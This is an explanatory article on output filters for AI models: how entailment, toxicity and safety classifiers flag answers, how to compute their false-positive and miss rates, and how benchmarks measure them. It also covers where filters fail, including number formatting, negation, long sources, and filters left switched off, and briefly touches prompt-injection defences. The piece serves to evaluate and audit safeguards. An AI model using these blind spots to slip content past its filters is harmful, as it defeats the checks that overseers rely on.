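# Entailment, toxicity and safety classifiers as output filters: how often they err and how human reviewers audit them

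## What an output filter does and how its errors are counted

An output filter is a classifier that checks an AI model's output before it reaches the user and can trigger an action, such as blocking or replacing the text. Companies that run chatbots, search assistants and coding tools use these filters because even a carefully trained model sometimes produces made-up facts, insults or dangerous information. The filter is also a model, and it stops some acceptable answers and lets some bad ones through. Most practical disputes about filters are about how often each of these errors happens.

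### From the model to the user

When a user asks a company's assistant a question, the model writes an answer and the application sends it to the filter, often with the question or the documents the answer draws on. The filter returns a score, which the application compares with a threshold. An answer that scores at or above the threshold is flagged, and one that scores below it goes to the user unchanged. Microsoft's Foundry platform has four places for a check: the user's prompt, the output and, for AI agents, the call to an outside tool and the tool's response. Some filters work while the text is still streaming. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, explains that a classifier can decline a request before any output appears or cut the answer off partway, in which case the application should discard the partial answer.

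After a filter flags something, the system can block, replace or reroute. Blocking is the simplest, and most popular chatbots then show a canned apology, according to Google's advice to developers. Replacement keeps the answer but alters the offending part. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a masking action that swaps personal details for tags such as {NAME}. Rerouting hands the request to another model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a biology classifier is triggered on Claude Fable 5, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. The second model need not be weaker, though; in September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked.

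A filter can also flag text without deciding what to do with it. In AWS's detect mode, the filter records what it finds but takes no action, so a customer can study its mistakes before they affect users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a first classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Other systems refer flagged cases to a person.

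Errors are harder to count when a filter can refer cases to a reviewer, because the usual error rates allow for only two outcomes. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a defence against prompt injection (hidden text that hijacks an AI agent's instructions) that could allow, deny or refer. When referrals were counted as flags, the defence had a false-positive rate of 11.70% and caught 94.77% of attacks. Counting them as passes in the same run cut the false-positive rate to 1.51% and the share of attacks caught to 0.80%. Both methods leave out the share of all traffic sent to a reviewer, which was 68.5%, too much for most services to review.

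### Support, abuse and harm

Developers build output filters to answer three different questions, and an answer can fail on any one of them while passing on the others.

An entailment classifier judges whether a given source text supports a claim. If a staff handbook grants 20 days of leave and the assistant reports 30, the answer is polite, harmless and wrong. AWS sells a check of this kind for assistants that answer from a company's own documents: the customer sets a minimum grounding score, and the service blocks any response that scores lower. (The score here measures support, so the flag falls below the line instead of above it.)

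A toxicity classifier scores text for abusive, hateful or insulting language without comparing it to a source. A response that faithfully quotes a slur from a court judgment passes the entailment check but may still score as toxic. Perspective, a free scoring service that Google developed, is a well-known example of a toxicity classifier. It is due to close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

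A safety classifier, also known as a guard model, judges whether text or an image violates a written harm policy. It can flag content that entailment and toxicity classifiers are not designed to catch, such as accurate, well-sourced and polite instructions for making a nerve agent. What counts as a violation depends on the policy. Anthropic trains its biology classifier on written rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content, and in summer 2026 it rewrote those rules to allow more everyday health questions. Flagging the same toxicology answer could therefore be correct under the old rules and an error under the new ones.

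Commercial products often bundle these checks. Microsoft, for example, lists groundedness, its term for support by a source, alongside hate, violence and self-harm in a single guardrail. Readers can learn little from an error rate for the whole guardrail unless they know which checks made the errors.

### The table of verdicts and truth

To count a filter's errors, evaluators need to know whether it flagged each output and whether that output really breaks the rule. They judge rule-breaking by a reference label, which they treat as correct. People usually supply these labels, and they often disagree about what counts as a violation. If those disagreements are set aside, every output falls into one of four cells. The table below gives the count in each cell for a service that produces one million outputs, 1,000 of them violating, and a filter that flags 90% of the violating outputs and 1%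 of the acceptable ones.

| | Violating | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 (false positives) | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 (misses) | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

All the standard measures are ratios of these numbers.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Violating outputs as a share of all outputs | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
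| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of violating outputs that the filter flags | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | Share of violating outputs that the filter passes | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| False-positive rate | Share of acceptable outputs that the filter flags | 9,990 / 999,000 = 1% |
| Specificity | Share of acceptable outputs that the filter passes | 989,010 / 999,000 = 99% |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that really are violating | 900 / 10,890 = 8.3% |
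| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are correct | 989,910 / 1,000,000 = 99.0% |

Sensitivity and the miss rate add up to 100%, and so do specificity and the false-positive rate, so two numbers, one from each pair, describe the filter at a given threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but increases misses. The names for these rates vary. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which covers filters on users' prompts, uses "safety risk" for the miss rate and "utility" for specificity.

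The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, since either could be called "the false alarm rate". Dividing the 9,990 false positives by all acceptable outputs gives a false-positive rate of 1%, while dividing them by all flagged outputs shows that 91.7% of flags are wrong. Precision and recall are just as easy to confuse. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) points out that a classifier can be right when it flags something and yet rarely flag anything, or the reverse. The classifier in that analysis, which sorted AI security incidents into categories, had a precision of 93% in its best category and 13% in its worst.

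The figures in the example are realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced disallowed content in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Per 100,000 turns, they counted 110.2 cases of sexual content, 63.4 of harassment, 39.0 of hate and 3.7 of self-harm, so a prevalence of 0.1% is near the top of the range for a single category. But automated graders produced these counts, and at such low rates a grader's errors matter a great deal. A grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable turn in a thousand would report about 100 cases per 100,000 even if the model produced no disallowed content.

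The example assumes a low miss rate for the filter. In the benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026), four dedicated guard models missed between 10.9% and 50.2% of violating items and wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 18.7% of acceptable ones. Live systems can have far lower false positive rates. Anthropic reports that its two-stage classifier refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic.

### How prevalence changes precision

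A filter with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate sounds good, and yet eleven of every twelve of its flags in the example are wrong. The reason is the size of the acceptable pile. One percent of 999,000 is a much larger number than 90% of 1,000. With *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

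The same relation is easier to see in odds. Before the filter runs, the odds that an output is violating are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by *s*/*f*, here 90, which gives 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. If prevalence rises to 10%, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and a flag raises them to 10 to 1. Precision therefore rises from 8.3% to 90.9% with the same filter.

| Prevalence | Flagged outputs | Precision | Misses | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
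|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 10 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 10,890 | 8.3% | 100 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 18,900 | 47.6% | 1,000 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 90.9% | 10,000 | 98.1% | 90.0% |

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula on a case outside AI safety. Their detector looked for the jolts that economic announcements cause in stock-index futures, and they used official calendars to check which detections were real. They ran it on three sets of dates. Precision was 100% where every date had a real announcement, 91% at a prevalence of 82%, and 18% at a prevalence of 10.5%. The formula predicted 17.7% for the third set, while the average of the first two results, 95.5%, was about five times too high. Huang and colleagues conclude that sensitivity and the false-positive rate carry over from one setting to another but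 precision does not. Their own counts qualify this a little, since the detector caught 126 of 140 announcements on the first set of dates and only about two-thirds on the others, so sensitivity also changes when the cases get harder. Their warning about validation still holds. Nearly any filter will have high precision on a test set made up almost entirely of violating items, so such a test set provides almost no information about false positives.

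Weaker filters have especially low precision when prevalence is low. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers, reports a calculated precision of 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 if 2% of references are fabricated. Roughly 24 of every 25 flags would then be false alarms. By the odds rule, the model is only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a genuine one.

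When violations are rare, cutting false positives raises precision far more than catching more violations does. In the million-output example, raising sensitivity to 100% would lift precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lift it to 47.4%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the same 47.4% for a fraud defence with these settings. The precision a filter needs depends on what happens after a flag. In that work's example, calling back to confirm a large bank transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. Similarly, flags that only send outputs to a second classifier can be wrong most of the time without much harm, but when a flag wrongly blocks an answer, the user doesn't get it.

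Accuracy hides all of this because acceptable outputs far outnumber violating ones. In the example, accuracy is 98.99%. If the filter caught none of the 1,000 violating outputs and still produced its 9,990 false positives, accuracy would fall only to 98.90%. Removing the filter would raise it to 99.9%.

The same thing happens with real data. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared an automated grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions about model responses, each covering one response and one category of harm. People had marked 146 of them harmful. The grader caught 70 of these, missed 76, and wrongly flagged 233 others, for a precision of 23.1% and a recall of 47.9%. Its verdicts on harmful versus harmless were still right 93.8% of the time, but a grader that never flagged anything would have been right 97.1% of the time. The harmful share was 2.9% for these responses and 17.1%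 for the prompts that led to them, so precision measured on prompts would be a poor guide to the same filter's precision on outputs.

### Which errors come to light

False positives and misses also differ in who finds out about them. A user whose harmless question is refused knows it immediately and may well complain. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic tells users that a notice appears whenever a safeguard switches them to another model, and asks them to report wrong blocks so that it can narrow its filters. Such complaints can push a company to reduce false positives, as happened with the biology classifier on Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting to frustrate legitimate users. It later retrained the classifier and announced that biology-related switches had fallen by about 85% in its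 tests. The announcement includes no matching figure for misses, and Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research.

Users can identify wrong blocks only if the service tells them when it has blocked something. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first obscured when its safeguards were acting on Fable 5, and that AI researchers objected. A user who receives a weaker answer without notice cannot tell whether it resulted from a false positive or the model answered poorly. Even when users are notified of every block, complaints cannot establish the false-positive rate, because many people rephrase the question or leave instead of complaining.

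Misses are even harder to notice. To the operator, a violating output that gets through looks like any of the 989,010 acceptable outputs that also passed. Someone who wanted dangerous instructions and got them will not report them, and someone who received an invented claim may not know that it was invented. Abusive text is a partial exception, because the person reading it is sometimes its target and may report it. A filter that never runs can also go unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that lasted eleven months.

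Reviewers also cannot measure the filter's sensitivity by checking only the outputs it flagged. If they read all 10,890, they would find that 900 are violating and could calculate the precision exactly, but they would not know how many violating outputs the filter missed. The sensitivity would be 90% with 100 misses and 9% with 9,100, and the flagged outputs would be the same in both cases. Reviewers therefore have to read outputs that the filter passed, and in the example, if they pick these at random, they will find about one miss in every 9,900 they read.

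## Entailment classifiers that check an answer against its source

Entailment classifiers come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise (here the source) and a hypothesis (here a claim from the answer) and chooses one of three labels. *Entailment* means the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* means the two cannot both be true, and *neutral* means the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. The staff handbook that grants 20 days of leave entails "staff get more than two weeks of leave", contradicts the assistant's figure of 30 days, and is neutral on whether staff can carry unused days into the next year.

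A filter usually needs only two labels, supported and unsupported, because claims that the source contradicts and claims that it never mentions are both unsupported. A violating output is then an answer with at least one unsupported claim, which researchers generally call a hallucination. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark the unsupported passages in nearly 18,000 model-written answers, and found that models added information missing from the source far more often than they contradicted it.

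### From an answer to a verdict

Most systems split the answer into claims, pick the parts of the source to compare them with, score each pair, combine the scores and apply a threshold. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example about free-trial rules. The source has four sentences: only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension; only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity; the trial lasts 14 days; and eligible users may request one seven-day extension.

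RT4CHART first uses a language model to split the answer into five claims, keeping every negation, quantity and date. The model does not see the source at this step, so the source's wording cannot influence the claims. RT4CHART then slides a two-sentence window along the source, which gives three overlapping passages, and a language model compares each claim with each passage. A claim is labelled contradicted if any passage contradicts it, and supported if at least one passage supports it and none contradicts it. Finally, the model checks each claim against the whole source, and the label from this check replaces the first.

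| Claim in the answer | Label from separate passages | Label from the whole source |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Entailed | Entailed |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | Not in source | Entailed |
| The trial includes priority email support | Not in source | Not in source |

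The evidence for the extension claim is in the first, second and fourth sentences of the source. No two-sentence window contains all three, so a system that checked only those windows would have flagged a correct claim. RT4CHART flags the whole answer if any claim is contradicted by the source or missing from it. It needs no threshold because its judge returns labels. Most classifiers return scores instead, and their verdict on an answer depends heavily on how those scores are combined.

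### How the main classifiers score support

Early attempts to apply natural language inference to summaries went badly. The models had learned from pairs of single sentences, and researchers gave them entire news articles. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, cite a test in which such models reached 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Their own method compares sentences with sentences. If *E*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that source sentence *i* entails answer sentence *j*, and the answer has *N* sentences, then

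score = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*(*i*, *j*)

In words, SummaC finds the best-supporting source sentence for each answer sentence and averages the results. Laban and colleagues illustrate it with a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
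| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The mean of the bottom row is 0.67. When the inference model received the whole article and summary at once, it assigned entailment a probability of 0.91, although nothing in the article supports the summary's third sentence.

A score of 0.67 is an improvement, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would still pass this summary. Averaging also hides a single error more thoroughly as answers get longer: nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 average 0.89. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, suggest taking the lowest sentence score instead, which would be 0.04 here, at the price of flagging more good answers. Laban and colleagues also trained a version that looks at the whole spread of scores in each column instead of only the highest. On their six datasets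 it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, against 72.1% for the simple formula. (Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing, or flagging nothing, earns 50% however rare the violations are.)

AlignScore, a later classifier, keeps the best-match-then-average rule but compares each answer sentence with source chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), so it can use evidence from neighboring sentences. Its developers trained it on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, including paraphrase and question answering. In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) cleaned this training set, kept about a tenth of it, added examples with altered names and numbers, and got a more accurate model.

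The larger difficulty was that people had labeled too few real errors to train on. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) used GPT-4 to generate training examples in two ways. The first starts with a human-written claim, which a model breaks into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. It then writes a document that includes all the pairs and therefore supports the claim. Next, GPT-4 writes another version without one sentence from one pair and checks that the remaining information no longer supports that pair's fact. The training set therefore contains pairs of similar documents with opposite labels, which a model can tell apart only by checking every fact.

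The other method starts from human-written documents. GPT-4 summarizes a passage in one sentence, the researchers delete the passage's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 more from an existing inference dataset. Their best model, which has 770 million parameters, was nearly as accurate as GPT-4 on a test of 13,000 claims. It cost 24 cents to run, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

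Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software, offers the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). The open version has only 110 million parameters. Vectara keeps most of the training details confidential, but Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) disclose in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the data included RAGTruth's training set. Vectara also uses HHEM to rank language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2% in October 2026. These rates are based on HHEM's verdicts, so they include its mistakes.

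A general-purpose language model can also check an answer against its source when prompted to. RAGAS, a widely used tool that takes this approach, splits an answer into statements and reports the fraction that a language model judges the source to support (*GSAR*, 2026). If an operator sets the passing threshold below 100%, an answer can pass even when the model judges some of its statements unsupported.

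### How errors add up over an answer

When one flagged claim is enough to flag an answer, small error rates on claims become large error rates on answers. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and an answer makes ten supported claims. If the errors are independent, all ten pass with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so the filter wrongly flags 40.1% of such answers. For a false-positive rate of *f* per claim and *n* supported claims per answer, the share of answers wrongly flagged is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

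| False-positive rate per claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26.0% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 95.8% |

Even a short answer can contain thirty claims. Tang and colleagues cite a set of biographies, each 110 to 150 words long, that break down into 26 to 41 facts each.

Errors are rarely independent. An oddly formatted source can make the classifier wrongly flag every claim that relies on it, which concentrates the false positives in a few answers. If all ten claims were always flagged together, only 5% of good answers would be flagged. The true figure for a given service usually lies between 5% and 40%, and the operator has to measure it on whole answers.

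Compounding also makes the filter look more sensitive than it is. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. If its errors are independent across claims, it will flag an answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim 87% of the time. The extra seven points come from cases where it misses the unsupported claim but wrongly flags a supported one, so a reviewer who sees only whether the answer was flagged will credit the filter with catching errors it missed.

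It is not clear that splitting sentences into smaller claims is worth the extra checks. When Tang and colleagues split each sentence into separate facts, GPT-4's average balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points and that of their own best model fell by 1.4, while the number of checks increased two to four times. Their test items were mostly single sentences, though. Hobbs and Hinson's commercial checker, GauntletScore, combines the verdicts of three models. They examined 15 news summaries that GauntletScore judged correctly and one of its component models got wrong. In eight of them, GauntletScore did better because it checked a multi-sentence summary one sentence at a time. Splitting a long answer into sentences seems to help more than splitting those sentences further.

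### Tests against human labels

In *TRUE*, the first broad comparison, Honovich and colleagues converted 11 human-labeled datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrase to yes-or-no labels for whether the source supports the entire text. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen supported text scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A large inference model averaged 81.5%, SummaC averaged 81.4%, and a method that generates questions from the text and looks up their answers in the source averaged 80.7%. Averaging the three scores raised the AUC to 86.0%, which suggests that the methods make different mistakes. AUC is calculated without choosing a threshold, so an operator cannot use it to predict how many errors a filter will make at a particular setting.

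LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that Tang and colleagues published with MiniCheck, comes closer to the conditions a deployed filter faces. It combines ten human-labeled datasets, mostly of sentences written by recent language models, with no deliberately inserted errors. Each classifier uses the same threshold on every dataset, as an off-the-shelf filter would. GPT-4 came first in 2024 with an average balanced accuracy of 75.3%, followed by the best MiniCheck model at 74.7%. AlignScore reached 70.4%. The trained version of SummaC scored 62.1%, below the untrained version. It had scored 74.4% on its own benchmark, with a threshold tuned for each dataset.

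The leaderboard has since added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset. In November 2026 its top five places were held by "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. The best of them, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45%. GauntletScore reached 79.51%, with a 95% interval from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. On the ten original datasets nimble-v4-max averages about 78%, only three points above GPT-4 in 2024. That is slow progress compared with how much language models improved at other tasks over the same period. Wrong labels may explain part of this, since even a perfect classifier loses points on them. In *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues rechecked 80 examples that the three best methods had all misjudged, and judged the human label wrong in 35.

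Hobbs and Hinson also report the two error rates separately, which is more useful than the average. The table compares GauntletScore with one of its component models, a commercial decision model, used alone.

| Test set | GauntletScore: false positives | GauntletScore: misses | Single model: false positives | Single model: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sentence news summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 5.0% | 42.1% | 2.6% | 63.2% |
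| One-sentence news summaries (AggreFact-XSum) | 35.1% | 15.0% | 23.5% | 24.9% |
| Wikipedia claims and their citations (WiCE) | 28.8% | 7.3% | 11.7% | 16.6% |
| Answers from supplied documents (RAGTruth) | 15.1% | 9.2% | 7.3% | 21.1% |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 39.5% | 40.5% | 29.9% | 48.7% |
| Mean of all 11 sets | 18.1% | 22.8% | 10.9% | 33.4% |

The same classifier with the same settings wrongly flags 5% of supported claims in one kind of text and 40% in another. On ExpertQA, every leading system scores about 60%, which is only a little better than guessing. Miss rates are also high on multi-sentence news summaries, but these rates are rough because that set has only 57 unsupported items.

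A classifier with higher balanced accuracy can still have lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of its flags are correct. The RAGTruth portion contains 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones, so 7.8% are unsupported. At the rates in the table, GauntletScore flags about 1,150 claims correctly and about 2,280 wrongly, for a precision of 34%. The single model flags about 1,000 correctly and about 1,100 wrongly, for a precision of 48%, even though its balanced accuracy on this set is two points lower.

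The original RAGTruth study tested detectors on whole answers. Niu and colleagues had six models answer everyday questions, describe businesses from structured data and summarize news, and two people labeled each answer independently. On the test answers, a prompted GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.9% of those with hallucinations, but its precision was only 46.9%. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 34.9% of the test answers contained hallucinations, which implies that GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged about 59% of the answers without them. A much smaller Llama 2 model, which Niu and colleagues had trained on RAGTruth, caught 80.7% of hallucinated answers with a precision of 76.9%, for a false-positive rate of roughly 13%. A newer detector used in the 2026 paper did about as well, with a precision of 80.8%, and missed 203 of roughly 940 hallucinated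 answers.

Some of those false positives were probably real errors that the original labels had missed. When reviewers rechecked 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of passages marked as errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues rechecked 2,675 answers and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels showed. With the corrected labels on the 408 answers, RT4CHART had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 71.8%, so it still missed more than a quarter of the bad answers.

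*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) deliberately leaves out easy cases. It took summaries by ten language models and kept those from articles on which popular detectors disagreed most. The best detector, a prompted GPT-4 Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, and the open version of HHEM reached 51%. These figures are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary traffic, and HHEM was at an extra disadvantage because its verdicts had helped to select the cases.

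Tamber and colleagues later did much better on FaithBench with FaithJudge, a model prompted with other summaries of the same article and people's notes on their errors. It flagged 322 of 396 summaries with clear hallucinations and 27 of 203 consistent ones, a sensitivity of 81% and a false-positive rate of 13%. This works for ranking language models on a fixed set of articles, but a live filter mostly checks answers against sources that nobody has annotated, so the operator cannot count on the same accuracy. Without such notes, the best method they tested averaged 77.4% across four datasets, and HHEM averaged 67.1% when it checked summaries claim by claim.

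Tests with planted errors can be far too easy. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on HaluEval, a dataset in which a language model wrote the hallucinations on request. It reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99.6%, but the same approach reached only 66% to 69% on two benchmarks with naturally occurring errors, RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+. Sources in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters, about seven times as long as those for RAGTruth's questions, and people labeled each sample up to six times. A detector's score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector (*Mycelium*, 2026), so a buyer should ask for results on naturally occurring errors in documents similar to their own, or collect them.

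### Typical mistakes

Entailment classifiers can wrongly accept or reject claims that contain numbers. Wang and colleagues gave AlignScore a passage that puts the Blue Ridge Mountains at about 2,000 ft. A claim with "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, and the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. When they misspelled the name of Napoleon's wife Marie Louise as "Mari Louze", the score stayed at 0.97. GauntletScore's separate rule for comparing numbers caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones.

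An answer can give the wrong time range even when every number in it comes from the source. According to one RAGTruth passage, the recommended time for a 3D ultrasound is between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, but the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer gave 20 to 32 weeks as the range for the best pictures. A classifier that only checks whether the numbers match would miss this error because both 20 and 32 appear in the passage.

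Word overlap misleads in a similar way. In an example from *TRUE*, the source credits Tommy Lee with producing some tracks and Michael Beinhorn with the drums, and the paraphrase swaps the two men. On 8,000 sentence pairs of this type, counting shared words had an AUC of 51%, no better than chance, while the large inference model had 86%. Shared words therefore don't mislead modern classifiers in most cases, but Hobbs and Hinson still found swapped sides among the errors that their single model missed in news summaries.

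Negation can cause errors both when the system splits the answer into claims and when it scores them. "Verification is not required" shares most of its words with a source sentence that requires verification, so the classifier may wrongly approve it. If the splitting step drops the "not", the classifier will correctly approve "Verification is required", a claim the answer never made. Yu and colleagues therefore instruct the splitting model to preserve negation.

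Some claims have to be checked against several parts of the source together. Tang and colleagues describe an interview in which one speaker reports that airlines blame delays on weather and labor problems. Another replies that weather is understandable but that the airlines should sort out their labor problems. A model summarized this as experts disagreeing that such factors are beyond the airlines' control, which is right about labor but wrong about weather. To catch the error, a classifier has to check labor and weather separately and connect the reply with the remark it answers. SummaC's formula cannot do this because it measures support from one source sentence at a time.

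Entailment classifiers make more errors when the source is long. In *TRUE*, the three best methods all became less accurate once the source passed 200 tokens. The decline is less steady in the newest results, where GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for sources under 200 words, 75.8% for those between 400 and 799, and 77.4% for longer ones.

Splitting can also strip a claim of its context. "It includes email support" doesn't identify the plan, so a source that covers several plans may support the claim for the wrong one. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims so that they could stand alone. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but did not improve average accuracy. They think this is because claim and source already shared a subject in these tests, and they still expect rewriting to matter when a system must first search for the right document.

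Classifiers can also misjudge a chatbot's small talk, which no source could support. Honovich and colleagues found that classifiers flagged a reply about stamp collecting because it included the remark "I've never heard of stamps". Such remarks accounted for 10 of the 62 misjudged dialogue replies they examined, and they suggest removing small talk before the check.

### When the source is wrong

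An entailment classifier checks only whether the source supports an answer, and the source may be false. Bao and colleagues imagine a passage that claims water has a smell. An answer that repeats this claim would pass the check, and the correct answer, "water is odorless", would count as a hallucination. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) recommends showing the passage next to the verdict so that a reviewer can judge the source too.

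Yu and colleagues defend the strict rule for cases where the documents are the authoritative record. If a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority support, the answer should come from the current product documentation, not from what the model learned in training. The rule makes less sense for a general assistant, which may usefully add a true fact that the source leaves out. FaithBench has a separate label, "benign", for additions that common knowledge supports, and FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 summaries that had this label. Whether these flags are false positives depends on what the operator wants the filter to enforce. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity* recommends explaining each flag to a person who can overrule it, rather than silently blocking the flagged text.

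## Toxicity classifiers and their systematic mistakes

A toxicity classifier has no source to check a text against, so it predicts how readers would react to the text. Google's Jigsaw unit launched one such classifier, Perspective, in 2017 to help newspapers and forums moderate comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023) that the team had designed Perspective for human conversations, and that chatbot developers had since begun using it to protect their generative models.

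### From raters to a score

Jigsaw shows each training comment to between three and ten raters, who mark whether they find it toxic. The label is the share who do, so a comment that six of ten raters mark as toxic gets a label of 0.6, according to a copy of Perspective's documentation published by ModsysML, a moderation tool. A model then learns to predict this share from the text alone. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a version that learned from 38 million labeled records, with a heavy skew toward English. If *y* is a comment's label and *p* is the model's prediction, training minimizes

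loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

For a label of 0.6, this loss is lowest when the prediction is also 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model to predict the share of raters who called the text toxic, rather than a yes or no. The labels also depend on who the raters are. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds of a toxic rating were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for other participants.

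The user of the score then sets a threshold. Jigsaw suggests trying 0.7 or 0.9 in studies of harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 when removing toxic text from training data, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias. Researchers who test language models usually choose 0.5. Jigsaw also advises against fully automated moderation, which includes output filters that block answers on the score alone.

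A higher Perspective score means that more readers would probably object, not that the text is more abusive. In an example from Jigsaw that a user quoted on GitHub, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because eight in ten people would find it toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that even this reading overstates the probability that a text is toxic, since Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. If a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in that dataset, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%, in traffic where only 1% of outputs are toxic.

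Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, without the conversation around it. Hartmann and colleagues say Jigsaw's documentation does not mention the character limit. Most comments fit within it, but an insult in the fourth paragraph of a chatbot's answer would not affect the score.

Detoxify is the most popular open alternative to Perspective. Its developers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so its definition of toxicity is much the same as Perspective's. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. The developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", so it would also score a chatbot's friendly swearing as toxic.

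### OpenAI's moderation model

OpenAI's free moderation model divides harmful content into thirteen categories, including hate, harassment, sexual content and advice on crime, and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the model's accuracy as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots precision against recall at different score thresholds.

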